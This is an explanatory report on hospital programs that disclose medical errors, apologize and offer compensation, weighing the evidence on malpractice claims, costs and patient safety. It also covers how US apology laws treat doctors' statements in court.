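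Another component, Care for the Caregiver, supports the clinicians involved. AHRQ's *Module 6* warns that their distress can be devastating and that the hospital may overlook it while everyone attends to the patient. Under CANDOR, support for staff begins when the event is reported and may include peer support or a referral to an employee assistance program. In the sponge case, the head of surgical nursing arranges for the nursing staff to talk through what happened and promises that leaders will act against any retaliation for speaking up. But Steve Kraman, who ran the Lexington program, told Canel and colleagues that "referring doctors to psychologists does not go very well".

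Telling the patient may be the easiest part of a program to adopt. In an earlier federally funded project, five large New York teaching hospitals had some success with disclosure but more difficulty with apology and compensation, according to AHRQ. Schulz describes a case in which the hospital stopped at disclosure. A nurse treating a 14-year-old girl for a severe allergic reaction injected ten times the intended dose of adrenaline, and into a vein instead of a muscle. The hospital told the family about the overdose before the girl left the emergency department. The girl eventually won compensation through a lawsuit but never got an apology. She knew that the hospital had later started a program of apologies and explanations, but not whether it had done anything to prevent another overdose.

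CANDOR works only within a single health system. If the sponge had turned up years later on another hospital's scan, the doctor who found it would have had no set procedure for telling the patient or the first hospital. According to Dossett, Miller and colleagues (2019) in *A Modified Communication and Optimal Resolution Program for Intersystem Medical Error Discovery*, cancer specialists seem to find other institutions' errors regularly. These specialists depend on other doctors for referrals and worry about losing them if they speak up. Dossett and colleagues set out to design a version of CANDOR for such cases.

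### Can a hospital judge its own care?

In a CRP, the organization that may owe compensation also decides whether it owes any. Its reviewers may work with the doctor or depend on the doctor for referrals, so even honest reviewers may give the doctor the benefit of the doubt.

Hospitals that run these programs say they have safeguards. Michigan promises an impartial review and will go through the results with the patient's lawyer. Some programs bring in outside experts. If the hospital finds that its care was reasonable, the patient can still sue, because they have signed nothing.

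The right to sue protects patients with severe injuries well, but it does little for the rest. In a survey that Canel and colleagues cite, more than half of the attorneys said they wouldn't take a malpractice case worth less than $250,000, even if they were almost certain to win. For a patient with a $40,000 injury, the hospital's finding is usually final. Outside experts may not help such a patient much either. At CRICO, the insurer for Harvard's teaching hospitals, the expert reports are confidential, so patients can't check the reasoning.

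Self-review failed in a different way in the sponge case. The hospital admitted fault from the start but got the cause wrong, because the first interviews missed the surgeon's behavior. Staff had reported him before, but nothing had happened. Even after the hospital learned of his behavior, his department chair kept praising his skill and productivity. When the hospital reviewed its old cases, it found that three of them involved him.

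Hickson and colleagues count the case as a success for the program because a hospital concerned only with legal exposure would have settled quietly and learned nothing about the surgeon. The comparison is fair, but the leaders discovered their mistake only because the patient happened to repeat the surgeon's remarks. The case is also hypothetical, so it can't show how often investigations go wrong or how often hospitals find out. Real hospitals may not know these rates. American hospitals now have to declare whether they have a CRP, but Gallagher says that most hospitals with one "are flying blind" about how well it works.

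### Patients without lawyers

The other main objection is that patients who negotiate without a lawyer may accept too little. Law professor Gabriel Teninbaum argues that patients can mistake a hospital's willingness to talk for a willingness to pay them in full. He calls the process "cooling the mark out", a phrase for calming the victim of a con so that he doesn't make trouble. In 2003, only 4 percent of hospitals with disclosure programs gave patients information about legal representation, according to a survey he cites.

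Boothman, Kraman and Wojcieszak, who all support these programs, told Canel and colleagues that patients without lawyers tend to ask for modest or insufficient sums. Patients may know what they have lost in wages so far but not what an injury will cost them in ten years. Some worry that asking for money will harm their relationship with their doctors. In Lexington, Kraman had to persuade some patients to take money they clearly deserved. These are the impressions of experienced people, not a comparison of settlements. Canel and colleagues wrote their report for a Boston hospital and interviewed no patients who had been through a program.

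An early settlement makes the problem worse because the waiver is final. If a patient accepts $50,000 and then needs another operation, he generally can't ask for more money. A patient in Copic's 3Rs program keeps the right to sue, though Canel and colleagues, citing Teninbaum, report that Copic doesn't allow patients to communicate with a lawyer during the process.

Canel and colleagues want hospitals to actively recommend that patients hire a lawyer, at least in serious cases. They argue that a statement such as "you are entitled to hire a lawyer" isn't neutral, because injured patients already have many reasons not to hire one. They also suggest that hospitals keep a list of experienced malpractice lawyers who represent patients. Such a list could look like a way to steer patients toward lawyers friendly to the hospital, but Boothman described finding a notably tough lawyer for a vulnerable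 patient who couldn't have found adequate counsel alone.

The interviewees disagreed about when patients should get a lawyer. Teninbaum wants patients to have one before they speak to the hospital's risk managers. Most of the others were less sure, and Wojcieszak saw no need for one until the conversation turns to compensation. Getting a lawyer early can have drawbacks. In California, the lawyer must then attend every conversation with the hospital. Partly for that reason, Stanford's program doesn't use its patient liaison, who isn't an attorney, with patients who have lawyers.

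How the patient's lawyer charges also matters. Suppose a hospital offers $90,000 and the patient hires a lawyer for the usual third of the total. The lawyer would have to raise the offer to $135,000 before the patient came out ahead. A lawyer charging $400 an hour for ten hours would only have to raise it to $94,000. Canel and colleagues therefore favor hourly fees, which also make sense because the hospital has already made an offer and the lawyer runs little risk of going unpaid.

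A lawyer has less leverage with a small claim. If the case is too small to take to court, the insurer has little reason to worry that the patient will refuse its offer, and a hospital could save money on its large cases through early settlement while underpaying its small ones. CRICO estimates a range of values for each case but doesn't share it with the patient, so the patient can't tell whether an offer is at the bottom of the range or below it. Canel and colleagues suggest giving patients more information about how the insurer valued their case. Still, many patients with small claims would get nothing from the courts, so even a low offer may leave them better off.

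## What happened to claims and costs when hospitals began telling patients?

Most hospitals that have published results reported fewer claims and lower costs after they began telling patients about errors and offering compensation. None saw the large increase in claims that defense lawyers had feared. But several of the studies compared a hospital mainly with its own past, in years when malpractice claims were falling in many places anyway. The best-controlled study, from Massachusetts, found smaller and less consistent improvements, although no hospital in it did worse.

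### The prediction that claims would rise

By the mid-2000s, some advocates of disclosure argued that it would save hospitals money because patients sue when they feel deceived. *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) tested this idea by modeling how disclosure would affect litigation. The researchers concluded that forecasts of fewer or cheaper lawsuits "do not withstand close scrutiny". They considered it more pressing to ask how large the increase in litigation might be.

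The prediction makes sense because few injured patients claim when nobody tells them anything. In the studies of New York, Utah and Colorado, only about 1.5 to 2.5 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim. Disclosure can therefore give many more patients a reason to claim than it can dissuade from claiming.

The argument can be written as a short formula. Suppose that a share *s* of injured patients would claim without disclosure. If disclosure deters a fraction *d* of them, it removes *ds* claims per injured patient. The other patients, a share of 1 − *s*, would have stayed silent. If disclosure prompts a fraction *q* of them to claim, it adds *q*(1 − *s*) claims per injured patient. Claims therefore rise when

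*q*(1 − *s*) > *ds*, or equivalently *q* > *ds* / (1 − *s*).

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 injured patients, 3 percent would claim without disclosure, and an honest explanation persuades half of those 300 not to. The hospital avoids 150 claims, but it also informs 9,700 patients who would not otherwise have claimed. If about 1.5 percent of them claim, the total returns to 300. If 5 percent claim, it rises to 635. Even if disclosure deterred all 300 original claimants, total claims would rise if more than about 3.1 percent of the other patients claimed.

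Total costs can fall even when the number of claims rises. If the hospital settles early and the average claim costs half as much as before, it can pay for 600 claims with the money it used to spend on 300. In the example, costs would then rise only if more than 450 of the 9,700 silent patients (about 4.6 percent) claimed.

The formula can't predict what will happen at a real hospital unless someone measures *d* and *q*. By 2007, only the veterans' hospital in Lexington had published liability results for a full program of disclosure and compensation.

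### Lexington's payments

Kraman and Hamm (1999) compared malpractice payments at Lexington with those at similar veterans' hospitals. Nine years after Lexington began its disclosure program, its total payments had moved from the top quarter of this group to the bottom quarter, according to *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010).

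The comparison with other veterans' hospitals helps, since a fall in payments across the system would not have changed Lexington's rank. But a hospital that starts near the top of a ranking often moves down without changing how it works, because a few large payments in bad years can put it there and the next years are likely to be more ordinary. A ranking by total payments also can't show whether more patients filed claims, because a hospital could pay many small claims and still spend less than one that lost two large lawsuits.

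Lexington's legal position was also unusual, because patients of veterans' hospitals bring their claims against the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act. A doctor who admitted a mistake therefore had less to fear personally. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that this legal setting and the hospital's largely veteran patient population may explain why few other hospitals followed its example.

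### Michigan before and after 2001

The University of Michigan Health System provided the first detailed figures from outside the veterans' system. It started its program in July 2001 and had it fully running by February 2003. Kachalia and colleagues analyzed 1,131 claims that the health system received between July 1995 and September 2007. They counted any request for compensation as a claim, including those that began with the hospital's own disclosure, and compared monthly rates before the program with rates after it was fully running.

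| Measure at Michigan | Before | After | Ratio of after to before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | 0.64 (0.44 to 0.95) |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.22 to 0.58) |
| Claims without a lawsuit per 100,000 patient encounters | 4.90 | 3.77 | 0.77 (0.52 to 1.14) |
| Total liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.66) |
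| Payments to patients per $1,000 of operating revenue | $16.64 | $6.90 | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.67) |
| Legal costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $2.26 | $0.88 | 0.39 (0.22 to 0.67) |

The median time to resolve a claim also fell, from 1.36 years for claims made before July 2001 to 0.95 years for all later ones.

The confidence interval for the fall in all claims is wide, from 5 to 56 percent. The fall in lawsuits is much clearer, from about 39 a year before Michigan's program to 17 a year afterwards. Thirty-five of the later claims were still open when the researchers finished, but even if all of them had become lawsuits, the yearly number would have been below 23. For claims that never became lawsuits, the data are consistent with no change.

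These results count against the predicted surge, especially since the total includes claims prompted by the hospital's own disclosures of error. The researchers left out payments under $5,000 to patients without lawyers, but there were only 33 of these over the whole period. They also left out claims against Michigan doctors working at other organizations' sites, which often had no disclosure program.

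The cost figures are somewhat less certain. The researchers could count only what the hospital had spent so far on open claims, nearly all of which came from the later period. The liability totals also exclude the larger budget that Michigan gave its risk managers. The researchers say the larger budget probably offset part of the legal savings, though they attribute most of the extra spending to patient safety work.

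Richard Boothman, who ran the program, co-wrote the paper. The paper concludes only that Michigan adopted disclosure "without increasing its total claims and liability costs". Its before-and-after comparison can't establish that disclosure reduces costs, though supporters of these programs often cite it as evidence of that.

### Where Michigan's savings came from

The Michigan health system saved $11.13 per $1,000 of revenue, and $9.74 of that, or about 88 percent, came from lower payments to patients. Legal costs, which disclosure programs are often credited with reducing, fell by about 61 percent but had been a small part of the total.

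Fewer patients also received money, even though the program was meant to compensate patients who would otherwise get nothing. Michigan paid about 53 claims a year before the program and 32 a year afterwards, and the share of closed claims that ended in payment fell from 50.5 to 42.8 percent.

Kachalia and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Safety work may have prevented injuries, and some patients may have been satisfied with an honest explanation and an apology. Patients and their lawyers may have been more willing to believe the hospital when it said its care had been reasonable. Michigan had also stopped paying small sums to get rid of weak claims. Kachalia and colleagues also raise the possibility that staff did not disclose every error.

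A hospital's liability costs fall when there are fewer injuries to compensate, and nobody loses out in that case. They also fall when patients with sound claims accept too little or never hear about the error, and those patients do lose out. Claims data can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show how many patients were injured, what they were told, or what their injuries cost them.

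Patients could also keep more money from smaller settlements if their lawyers took less. Michigan's researchers report that many patients' lawyers now charge by the hour when the health system has admitted an error. UW Medicine says that patients receive a larger share of settlement money under these programs. They could still end up with less money if the settlements are much smaller.

Adams and colleagues (2014) looked separately at gastroenterology claims at Michigan and also found fewer claims, lower costs and faster resolution, according to the review by Schultz, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors*. This suggests that the improvement reached at least one specialty. But because the study covers the same health system and program, it is not an independent test of whether disclosure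 would work elsewhere.

### Massachusetts and its comparison hospitals

The best evidence comes from Massachusetts because researchers there could compare hospitals that ran a disclosure program with similar hospitals that didn't. The program, CARe (Communication, Apology and Resolution), ran at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and at hospitals in the Baystate system.

Mello and colleagues (2017) described how the program handled 989 events. According to Healio (2017), 91 percent of the events did not meet the program's criteria for compensation. The median payment for those that did was $75,000. Five percent of all the events led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit.

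Five percent is low, but it doesn't show whether disclosure raised or lowered claims, because nobody knows how many of these patients would have claimed if the hospitals had said nothing. It also isn't directly comparable to the 1.5 to 2.5 percent of negligent injuries that led to claims in the older studies, because most of the Massachusetts events did not qualify for compensation. Healio contrasts the $75,000 median with a national median of $225,000 for patients who won malpractice lawsuits, but that comparison is biased in the program's favor. Lawyers mostly take cases with severe injuries to court, so those awards would be larger even if hospitals valued every injury the same way.

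The second study, published by Kachalia and colleagues in 2018, looked at claims before and after the program and compared the trends with those at hospitals without one. The rate of new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the program's hospitals. Other outcomes showed no clear change, and liability trends didn't worsen at any of the program's hospitals.

Summaries of this study can seem to contradict each other. Fierce Healthcare, in *Study: Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*, emphasizes the fall in claims. In a one-line table entry, Schultz and colleagues list the same study as showing no evidence of an effect on claims, costs or speed of resolution. Both readings are understandable because results differed between hospitals, but neither the headline nor the table entry conveys that no hospital got worse.

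The lack of a clear effect could also reflect how few claims a single hospital receives. A hospital that averages 20 claims a year will see from about 12 to 29 by chance alone, so a real fall of a quarter could easily go unnoticed. The study is good evidence against a large surge in claims, but a small increase at one hospital could also have gone undetected.

### Tennessee's larger falls

Erlanger Health System in Chattanooga, Tennessee, reported some of the largest improvements. It began its program in January 2009, and LeCraw and colleagues (2018) compared its results before and after that date, using data from 2004 to 2015. Claims fell by 66 percent, defense costs by 51 percent and the time to close a case by 53 percent, according to Insurance Journal (2018). The American Association for Physician Leadership puts the saving in defense costs at about $416,550 per 1,000 admissions.

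The results of Erlanger's disclosure program are hard to interpret because Tennessee changed its malpractice law three months before the program began. In October 2008, the state started requiring patients to give notice before filing a malpractice lawsuit and to certify that an expert supported their case. Any fall in claims at Erlanger could have come from the new law, the program or both.

A follow-up published in 2025 compared Erlanger with the rest of Tennessee, which was subject to the same law. Claims at Erlanger fell by 42 percent and defense costs by 58 percent relative to the rest of the state, according to a summary in an opinion article by the psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca (2026), *Medical apology laws don’t reduce malpractice lawsuits*.

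If the two studies covered the same years and counted claims in the same way, their results imply that claims in the rest of the state also fell by about 41 percent, while defense costs there rose by about 17 percent. (Erlanger's claims fell to 34 percent of their earlier level, and 0.34 divided by 0.58 is about 0.59.) This is only a rough check, because the periods and methods may well differ. It suggests that much of the original fall in claims would have happened without the program, but that the savings on legal defense may have been larger than they first appeared.

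### The federal demonstration projects

The federal government also paid for trials in other settings. AHRQ describes seven demonstration projects, which tried to improve communication, prevent harm through better clinical practices or find other ways to settle claims. The University of Illinois Medical Center at Chicago, the University of Texas, the University of Washington and New York's state court system received money for communication projects, in which they trained staff in disclosure and set up programs loosely based on Michigan's.

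Illinois reported the most favorable results for liability. Lambert and colleagues (2016) compared trends before and after the program and found that the number of claims fell by about half. Legal expenses and settlement amounts also fell, while staff filed nearly twice as many incident reports. Like Michigan's, the Illinois results come from a single academic health system compared with its own past.

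New York's five teaching hospitals struggled with apology and compensation, the parts of the Michigan approach that admit fault or cost money. Kachalia and colleagues warn that their findings from Michigan don't apply to hospitals that disclose errors without offering compensation. A patient who hears about a serious error and receives no offer has new evidence and an unpaid loss, which is a good reason to hire a lawyer. A rise in claims at the New York hospitals would therefore have been weak evidence against Michigan's program, and Michigan's savings don't show that partial programs are safe.

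### What else could explain the falls

Malpractice claims were already declining in many places. In Michigan, claims reported to state regulators fell from 2000 to 2007, which covers most of the period after the program began. Suppose claims at a hospital with a program fall from 100 to 60, while claims at similar hospitals without one fall from 100 to 80. The first hospital can truthfully report a 40 percent reduction, but its claims are only 25 percent lower than if it had followed the general trend.

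Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so they used the health system's own actuarial forecasts, which were based on outside factors and its claims before the program. From 2003 to 2008, total costs were about 39 percent below the forecast, and the claims rate was more than 25 percent below. The simple before-and-after comparison showed larger falls, of 59 percent in costs and 36 percent in the claims rate, although the periods and measures differ. The actuaries had assumed that the claims rate would stay roughly level, so their forecast did not allow for the decline that then occurred in the rest of the state.

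Changes in malpractice law are another possible cause. In 1994, Michigan limited payments for pain and suffering, required six months' notice before a lawsuit and set stricter rules for expert witnesses. These changes probably affected claims at the health system, but they don't easily explain why the claims rate was flat from 1995 until the program started in 2001 and then began to fall. The notice period may still have helped the program work.

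Hospitals also chose whether to adopt these programs. The early adopters had committed leaders and often insured their own doctors, as Michigan did, so hospitals that depend on outside insurers may get different results. Publication is also selective, because a hospital whose claims rose after it began disclosing errors would have little reason to publish the result.

Safety work is the hardest factor to separate from disclosure because the programs include both. In April 2002, Michigan began linking its claims investigations with peer review and quality improvement. If claims then fell because fewer patients were injured, the program may have caused the fall, but the conversations with patients may not have. A hospital that adopted only the conversations could see different results.

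| Site | Comparison | Explanations it helps to rule out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington | Similar veterans' hospitals | A general fall in payments across veterans' hospitals | A return to normal after bad years; the unusual legal setting |
| Michigan | Its own past and an actuarial forecast | A decline that had begun before 2001 | The later statewide fall in claims; safety work |
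| Illinois | Its own past | A decline that had begun before the program | Outside changes at the same time; safety work |
| Massachusetts | Hospitals without a program | Trends and laws that affected both groups | Differences between hospitals that volunteered and those that didn't; safety work |
| Tennessee, 2018 study | Its own past | None of the outside causes | The 2008 law; the statewide trend; safety work |
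| Tennessee, 2025 study | The rest of the state | The 2008 law and the statewide trend | Anything else that changed at this one health system |

None of these studies assigned hospitals to a program at random. A large hospital system could come close to random assignment by introducing disclosure at its hospitals in a random order and comparing those that had started with those still waiting. The study would need many hospitals because each receives few claims.

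### The reviewers' verdicts

Schultz and colleagues reviewed 18 studies from 2011 onward on ways to reduce complaints and claims against doctors. Fourteen had no control group. Five of the 18 dealt with communication-and-resolution programs (CRPs), and one of those was itself a review of research in obstetrics. Four of the five generally reported better results after the programs began. The exception was the 2018 Massachusetts study, the only one of the five with a concurrent comparison group.

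They conclude that the evidence offers some support for these programs but is very weak. They also scored how well each study was carried out, and the 2018 Tennessee study met 10 of 12 criteria, compared with 8 for the Massachusetts study. The scores come from different checklists, however, because only one of the studies had a control group. Even a carefully conducted before-and-after study can't show what would have happened without the program.

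AHRQ commissioned its own rapid review (Sokol-Hessner, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) for *Making healthcare safer IV*, the fourth edition of its survey of patient safety practices. In slides for a keynote at a Massachusetts forum that year, a contributor to an AHRQ-funded review of CRPs wrote that strong evidence of effectiveness "has been lacking", especially on outcomes for patients, families and many clinicians (hosted by the Betsy Lehman Center, 2025). The slides also call the programs "best practice" and list national and international bodies that endorse them. These statements can both be true, because those bodies may support disclosure on ethical grounds whatever its effect on claims.

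Thomas Gallagher, who helps hospitals set up CRPs, and Allen Kachalia, who led the Michigan study, helped write the federal review. They had no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

Lesaca also describes a 2026 review in the *Journal of Patient Safety and Risk Management*, which found that claims and legal costs fell, while lawsuit rates, settlement amounts and resolution times either fell or stayed the same. The reviewers considered this evidence limited, and they found even less on how the programs affected patients, families and staff. UW Medicine, Gallagher's own institution, says that hospitals' liability costs are "the same or lower" with a CRP. That is a fair summary of the published results if "the same" gets as much weight as "lower".

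### Why the surge may not have appeared

Hospitals may have told fewer previously unaware patients about errors than the prediction assumed. In July 2001, Michigan began by changing how it responded to people who had already made a claim. The program only later began identifying injuries through reports from staff, patients and others. Disclosure couldn't prompt people to file claims they had already filed, so this early phase could only reduce the number of lawsuits. Nobody has published the share of injured patients at Michigan who learned of an error they would never have discovered. If that share was small, the program did not really test the effect of routine disclosure, which *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* had modeled.

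The break-even formula also leaves out a large group of claimants. In the older studies, most claims came from patients who had suffered no negligence that reviewers could identify. A convincing explanation might persuade some of these people to drop their claims. Suppose that in the earlier example, another 900 claims came from such patients and that disclosure deterred a fifth of them. The hospital would avoid 180 more claims, and the break-even share of silent patients would rise from about 1.5 to 3.4 percent. These numbers are illustrative too, but CRPs do hold many conversations of this kind. Insurance Journal reports that 65 percent of the adverse events at Erlanger involved no medical error. (An explanation might also prompt a few patients with a weak case to claim, which would reduce this benefit.)

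Early offers may have kept many claims out of court without reducing the number of people who asked for money. This would fit Michigan's results, where lawsuits fell sharply but other claims showed no clear change, and would explain why cases closed faster. The average cost of a lawsuit also fell, from about $406,000 to $228,000, so the health system was probably settling some of its most expensive disputes before they reached court.

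Some patients may not want to sue a hospital that has treated them honestly. MDedge's *Disclosing medical errors* cites an attorney who had represented both doctors and patients for more than 25 years and who blamed much of patients' dissatisfaction on doctors' attitudes and denial, more than on the negligence itself. That is one lawyer's impression, drawn from people who had already sought legal help. Lesaca cites a 2025 study in which physical and emotional harm were strong reasons to consider suing, while an apology made little difference. The study tested written apologies on their own, so it doesn't rule out an effect from a full explanation and a fair offer, but it makes it less likely that the apology itself was responsible for Michigan's results.

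If claims stayed low because few patients learned anything new, another hospital that found and disclosed far more of its errors might still face the predicted increase in claims. If early offers kept claims low, other hospitals would need money and the authority to settle quickly. The published studies don't show how much each factor contributed.

### Did care become safer?

CRPs are supposed to prevent injuries as well as respond to them. For example, they might prevent injuries by encouraging staff to report more problems, since staff would expect the hospital to fix them.

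Staff and others at Michigan reported 2,660 incidents to risk managers in fiscal year 2001 and 15,650 in 2008, according to Kachalia and colleagues. The increase suggests that employees did not stop filing reports once the hospital began sharing its findings with patients, which had been a reasonable fear. The program may not have caused the increase, since reports had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, before the program existed. A hospital that records more incidents may also be finding more problems without preventing any of them.

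In Massachusetts, reviews of CARe events often led to safety improvements, according to Healio. This evidence is more direct because it concerns what the hospitals did after an injury. But a hospital can rewrite a procedure or retrain its staff without reducing harm. Experts cited in Fierce Healthcare's coverage of the later claims study said researchers still needed to look for a direct link between the programs and patient safety.

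Fewer claims are not good evidence of safer care either. Only a small share of injuries lead to claims, so a hospital's claims could fall by half while its injury rate stayed the same. Lower payments could even weaken hospitals' financial reason to prevent injuries, since malpractice liability is meant to encourage prevention by making them pay for the harm they cause. Michigan's payments to patients fell by more than half, so unless the number of injuries fell by a similar amount, each one cost the health system less than before.

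Researchers could test the effect on safety by reviewing random samples of medical records for preventable injuries, as the Harvard team did in New York. They would compare records from before and after a program starts, and do the same at comparison hospitals over the same years. This would be expensive, but it would not depend on whether patients filed claims or staff filed reports. None of the intervention studies that Schultz and colleagues reviewed had measured deaths or other effects on patients' health.

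## What do apology laws protect, and have they reduced lawsuits?

An apology law is a rule of evidence that stops a patient from using certain apologies in court to prove that a doctor was at fault. As of October 2020, 39 states and the District of Columbia had one, according to *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (2021). Most of these laws cover expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. Legislators passed them mainly to reduce malpractice lawsuits, but researchers disagree about whether the laws have done so. Early studies found faster settlements and smaller payments, while later studies with fuller data found more lawsuits against some doctors and higher insurance premiums.

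### Why a jury can usually hear an admission

Courts generally exclude secondhand accounts of what someone said outside the courtroom, because the speaker wasn't under oath and nobody could question them at the time. They make an exception when one party to a lawsuit uses the other party's statements against them, which lawyers call admissions of a party opponent. For example, a patient who sues a doctor can repeat in court what the doctor said at the bedside, and the doctor is there to deny or explain it.

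A statement doesn't have to be a confession to be admitted as evidence. McMichael (2018), in *The Failure of "Sorry"*, cites a note in which the committee behind Tennessee's rule said a court might well admit a defendant's remark that he was sorry the plaintiff had suffered so much. He also cites *Phinney v. Vinson*, a 1992 Vermont case in which the court allowed a doctor's apology as evidence.

Apology laws assume that doctors want to apologize but fear that a jury will hear about it, and that patients often sue out of anger that an apology might have prevented. If the law removed the risk of apologizing, the reasoning goes, doctors would apologize more and patients would sue less. McMichael describes a well-known 1992 survey of families who had filed malpractice claims over injuries around birth. Twenty-four percent said they filed when they realized that the doctors had not been completely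 honest with them, the same share as said they needed the money.

Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986 and Texas the second in 1999. Most other states followed within about ten years. In 2005, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama, then both senators, proposed a federal version, but Congress never passed it.

### Three sentences at the bedside

Suppose a doctor gives a patient too much of a blood thinner and the patient bleeds badly. The doctor might say "I'm sorry this happened", "I'm sorry, I gave the wrong dose" or "It was my fault". State law determines whether a jury can hear the statement.

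The North Carolina General Assembly's *Rule 413* (2004) is a partial law. It keeps out of evidence statements "apologizing for an adverse outcome in medical treatment", along with offers of corrective treatment and free help for the patient. It doesn't mention admissions of fault, and according to a legal commentary in the National Law Review, it won't protect a doctor's statement such as "I made a mistake".

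Colorado passed the first full apology law in 2003. It covers statements and gestures "expressing apology, fault, sympathy, commiseration, condolence, compassion, or a general sense of benevolence", according to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 13-25-135*.

| The doctor's words | No apology law | North Carolina's partial law | Colorado's full law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry this happened" | Usable in court | Protected | Protected |
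| "I'm sorry, I gave the wrong dose" | Usable in court | "I'm sorry" protected, the rest probably usable | Probably all protected |
| "It was my fault" | Usable in court | Probably usable | Protected |

The uncertain entries depend on how a court reads the statute. In Colorado, "I'm sorry, I gave the wrong dose" should be protected because it expresses both apology and fault. "You received three times the intended dose," said alone, states a fact, and a court might not read it as expressing either. *Apology laws and malpractice liability* (Fields, Mello and Kachalia, 2020) treats explanations as a separate category, which only a minority of states protect.

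Some partial laws explicitly leave statements of fault unprotected. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 409.1* keeps out only the "portion" of a statement that expresses sympathy, so a jury could hear that the doctor gave the wrong dose without hearing that the doctor was sorry. Virginia's law also explicitly excludes statements of fault from its protection.

Whether a statement is protected can also depend on who makes it, to whom and when. Colorado's law covers statements by health care providers and their employees to the patient or the patient's relative or representative, so it wouldn't cover a remark to a colleague. Wisconsin's applies only to statements made before legal proceedings begin. About a third of the state laws extend beyond health care, according to Fields and colleagues.

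Experts disagree on how many full laws there are, partly because many statutes protect an "apology" without defining the word. Urology Times's *Sorry not sorry medicine's apology dilemma evolves* lists six states: Arizona, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, South Carolina and Wisconsin. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2016) noted in a draft of their study of apology laws that other published counts range from five to eight.

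### Ohio's dispute over the word "apology"

Ohio's statute has nearly the same list as Colorado's but omits "fault". In 2011, an Ohio appeals court decided in *Davis v. Wooster Orthopaedics & Sports Medicine* that a jury could therefore hear a doctor's admission of fault. Another appeals court later disagreed in *Stewart v. Vivian*, and the Ohio Supreme Court had to choose between the two interpretations.

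In February 2010, Michelle Stewart entered a hospital's psychiatric unit after a suicide attempt. Her psychiatrist, Rodney Vivian, ordered staff to check on her every 15 minutes. The next day her husband found her unconscious after another attempt, and she died several days later. Before her death, Vivian went to the intensive care unit and spoke briefly with the family, who asked him to leave.

The trial judge heard three irreconcilable accounts of that conversation, according to the legal blog post *Merit decision apology statute meant to keep out admissions of fault* (2017). The husband recalled Vivian calling it a terrible situation but adding that the man's wife had told Vivian she wanted to kill herself. He remembered no apology. Vivian testified that he had said he was "sorry this has happened". The judge decided that Vivian had tried to commiserate but had done it badly, and kept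 his words from the jury. The jury found in Vivian's favor.

In 2017 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state's apology law can protect admissions of fault. The court relied on a dictionary that defined "apology" partly as admitting a wrong and expressing regret. Under the court's definition, an apology must express regret for an unanticipated outcome and may include an acknowledgment that the care was substandard (*Stewart v. Vivian*, 2017, Justia).

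The justices split five to two over whether Vivian had apologized, and the majority upheld the judge's decision to exclude his words. Chief Justice Maureen O'Connor thought he had shown at most shock and surprise, but no regret. She argued that "there must be a limit based on the actual content of the statements", since otherwise a doctor could keep any remark out of court by claiming he had meant to console someone.

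Under this ruling, "I'm sorry, I gave the wrong dose" is protected in Ohio, but "It was my fault" on its own might not be, because it expresses no regret. North Carolina's rule doesn't define "apologizing" either, so a court there could adopt Ohio's reasoning and protect more than the National Law Review commentary expects. Courts in Tennessee and Virginia can't do the same. The laws were supposed to let doctors speak without worrying about each word, but in Ohio it took six years and a Supreme Court decision to settle whether a common kind of apology, one that admits fault, was protected.

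### What a patient can still prove

Even a full apology law keeps only the doctor's words to the patient or family out of evidence. The patient's lawyer can still use the medication record, call the nurse who saw the dose given, and ask the doctor under oath what the dose was. An expert can then testify that a competent doctor would have given less.

How much a patient loses when a doctor's admission is excluded depends on the other evidence. If a scan shows a surgical sponge left inside the patient, the surgeon's admission adds little. If a doctor overlooked a symptom and wrote a vague note about the visit, the admission may be the patient's best evidence, and keeping it from the jury could defeat a sound claim. Legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Yotam Kaplan call these laws "de-facto tort reform", meaning they protect defendants from liability much as a cap on damages does. A defender of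 the laws could reply that without them, the doctor would have said nothing and the patient would have no admission to use anyway.

Iowa in 2015 and Colorado in 2019 passed a different kind of law, known as a CANDOR act, which protects a whole disclosure process. A doctor or hospital can invite the patient to a confidential discussion of what went wrong. The acts protect what the two sides communicate there, including explanations and offers of compensation, which most apology laws don't protect. They don't cover the patient's ordinary medical records. The protection applies only once someone starts the formal process, so a Colorado doctor who apologizes at the bedside before that still depends on the state's 2003 apology law. The main studies of claims under apology laws use data that end by 2011, so they can't show how the CANDOR acts have worked.

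### Ho and Liu: faster settlements and smaller payments

The economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu were the first to measure what apology laws did to malpractice payments. Their explanation of why the laws might work starts with a patient deciding whether to settle or go to trial. Let *J* be the award the patient can expect at trial, and suppose the doctor's side offers a fraction *λ* of it as a settlement. Going to trial would bring in an extra (1 − *λ*)*J*. It would also cost the patient *c* in money and *ψ* in stress and reluctance to face the doctor in court. The patient settles when

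*c* + *ψ* > (1 − *λ*)*J*.

An apology increases *ψ*, because it's harder to take someone to court after they have apologized. Without an apology law, the apology also increases *J*, because the jury will hear it. The law removes only the effect on *J*.

For example, a patient who has received an apology might expect $200,000 at trial and be offered 80 percent of that, or $160,000, to settle. A trial would bring another $40,000 and cost the patient the equivalent of $35,000, so the patient refuses the offer. If an apology law reduces the expected award to $150,000, the offer falls to $120,000 and the gain from a trial to $30,000, so the patient settles. Ho and Liu count this as a gain for society because nobody pays for a trial. The patient is still worse off, with $120,000 instead of the equivalent of $165,000 after the costs of a trial.

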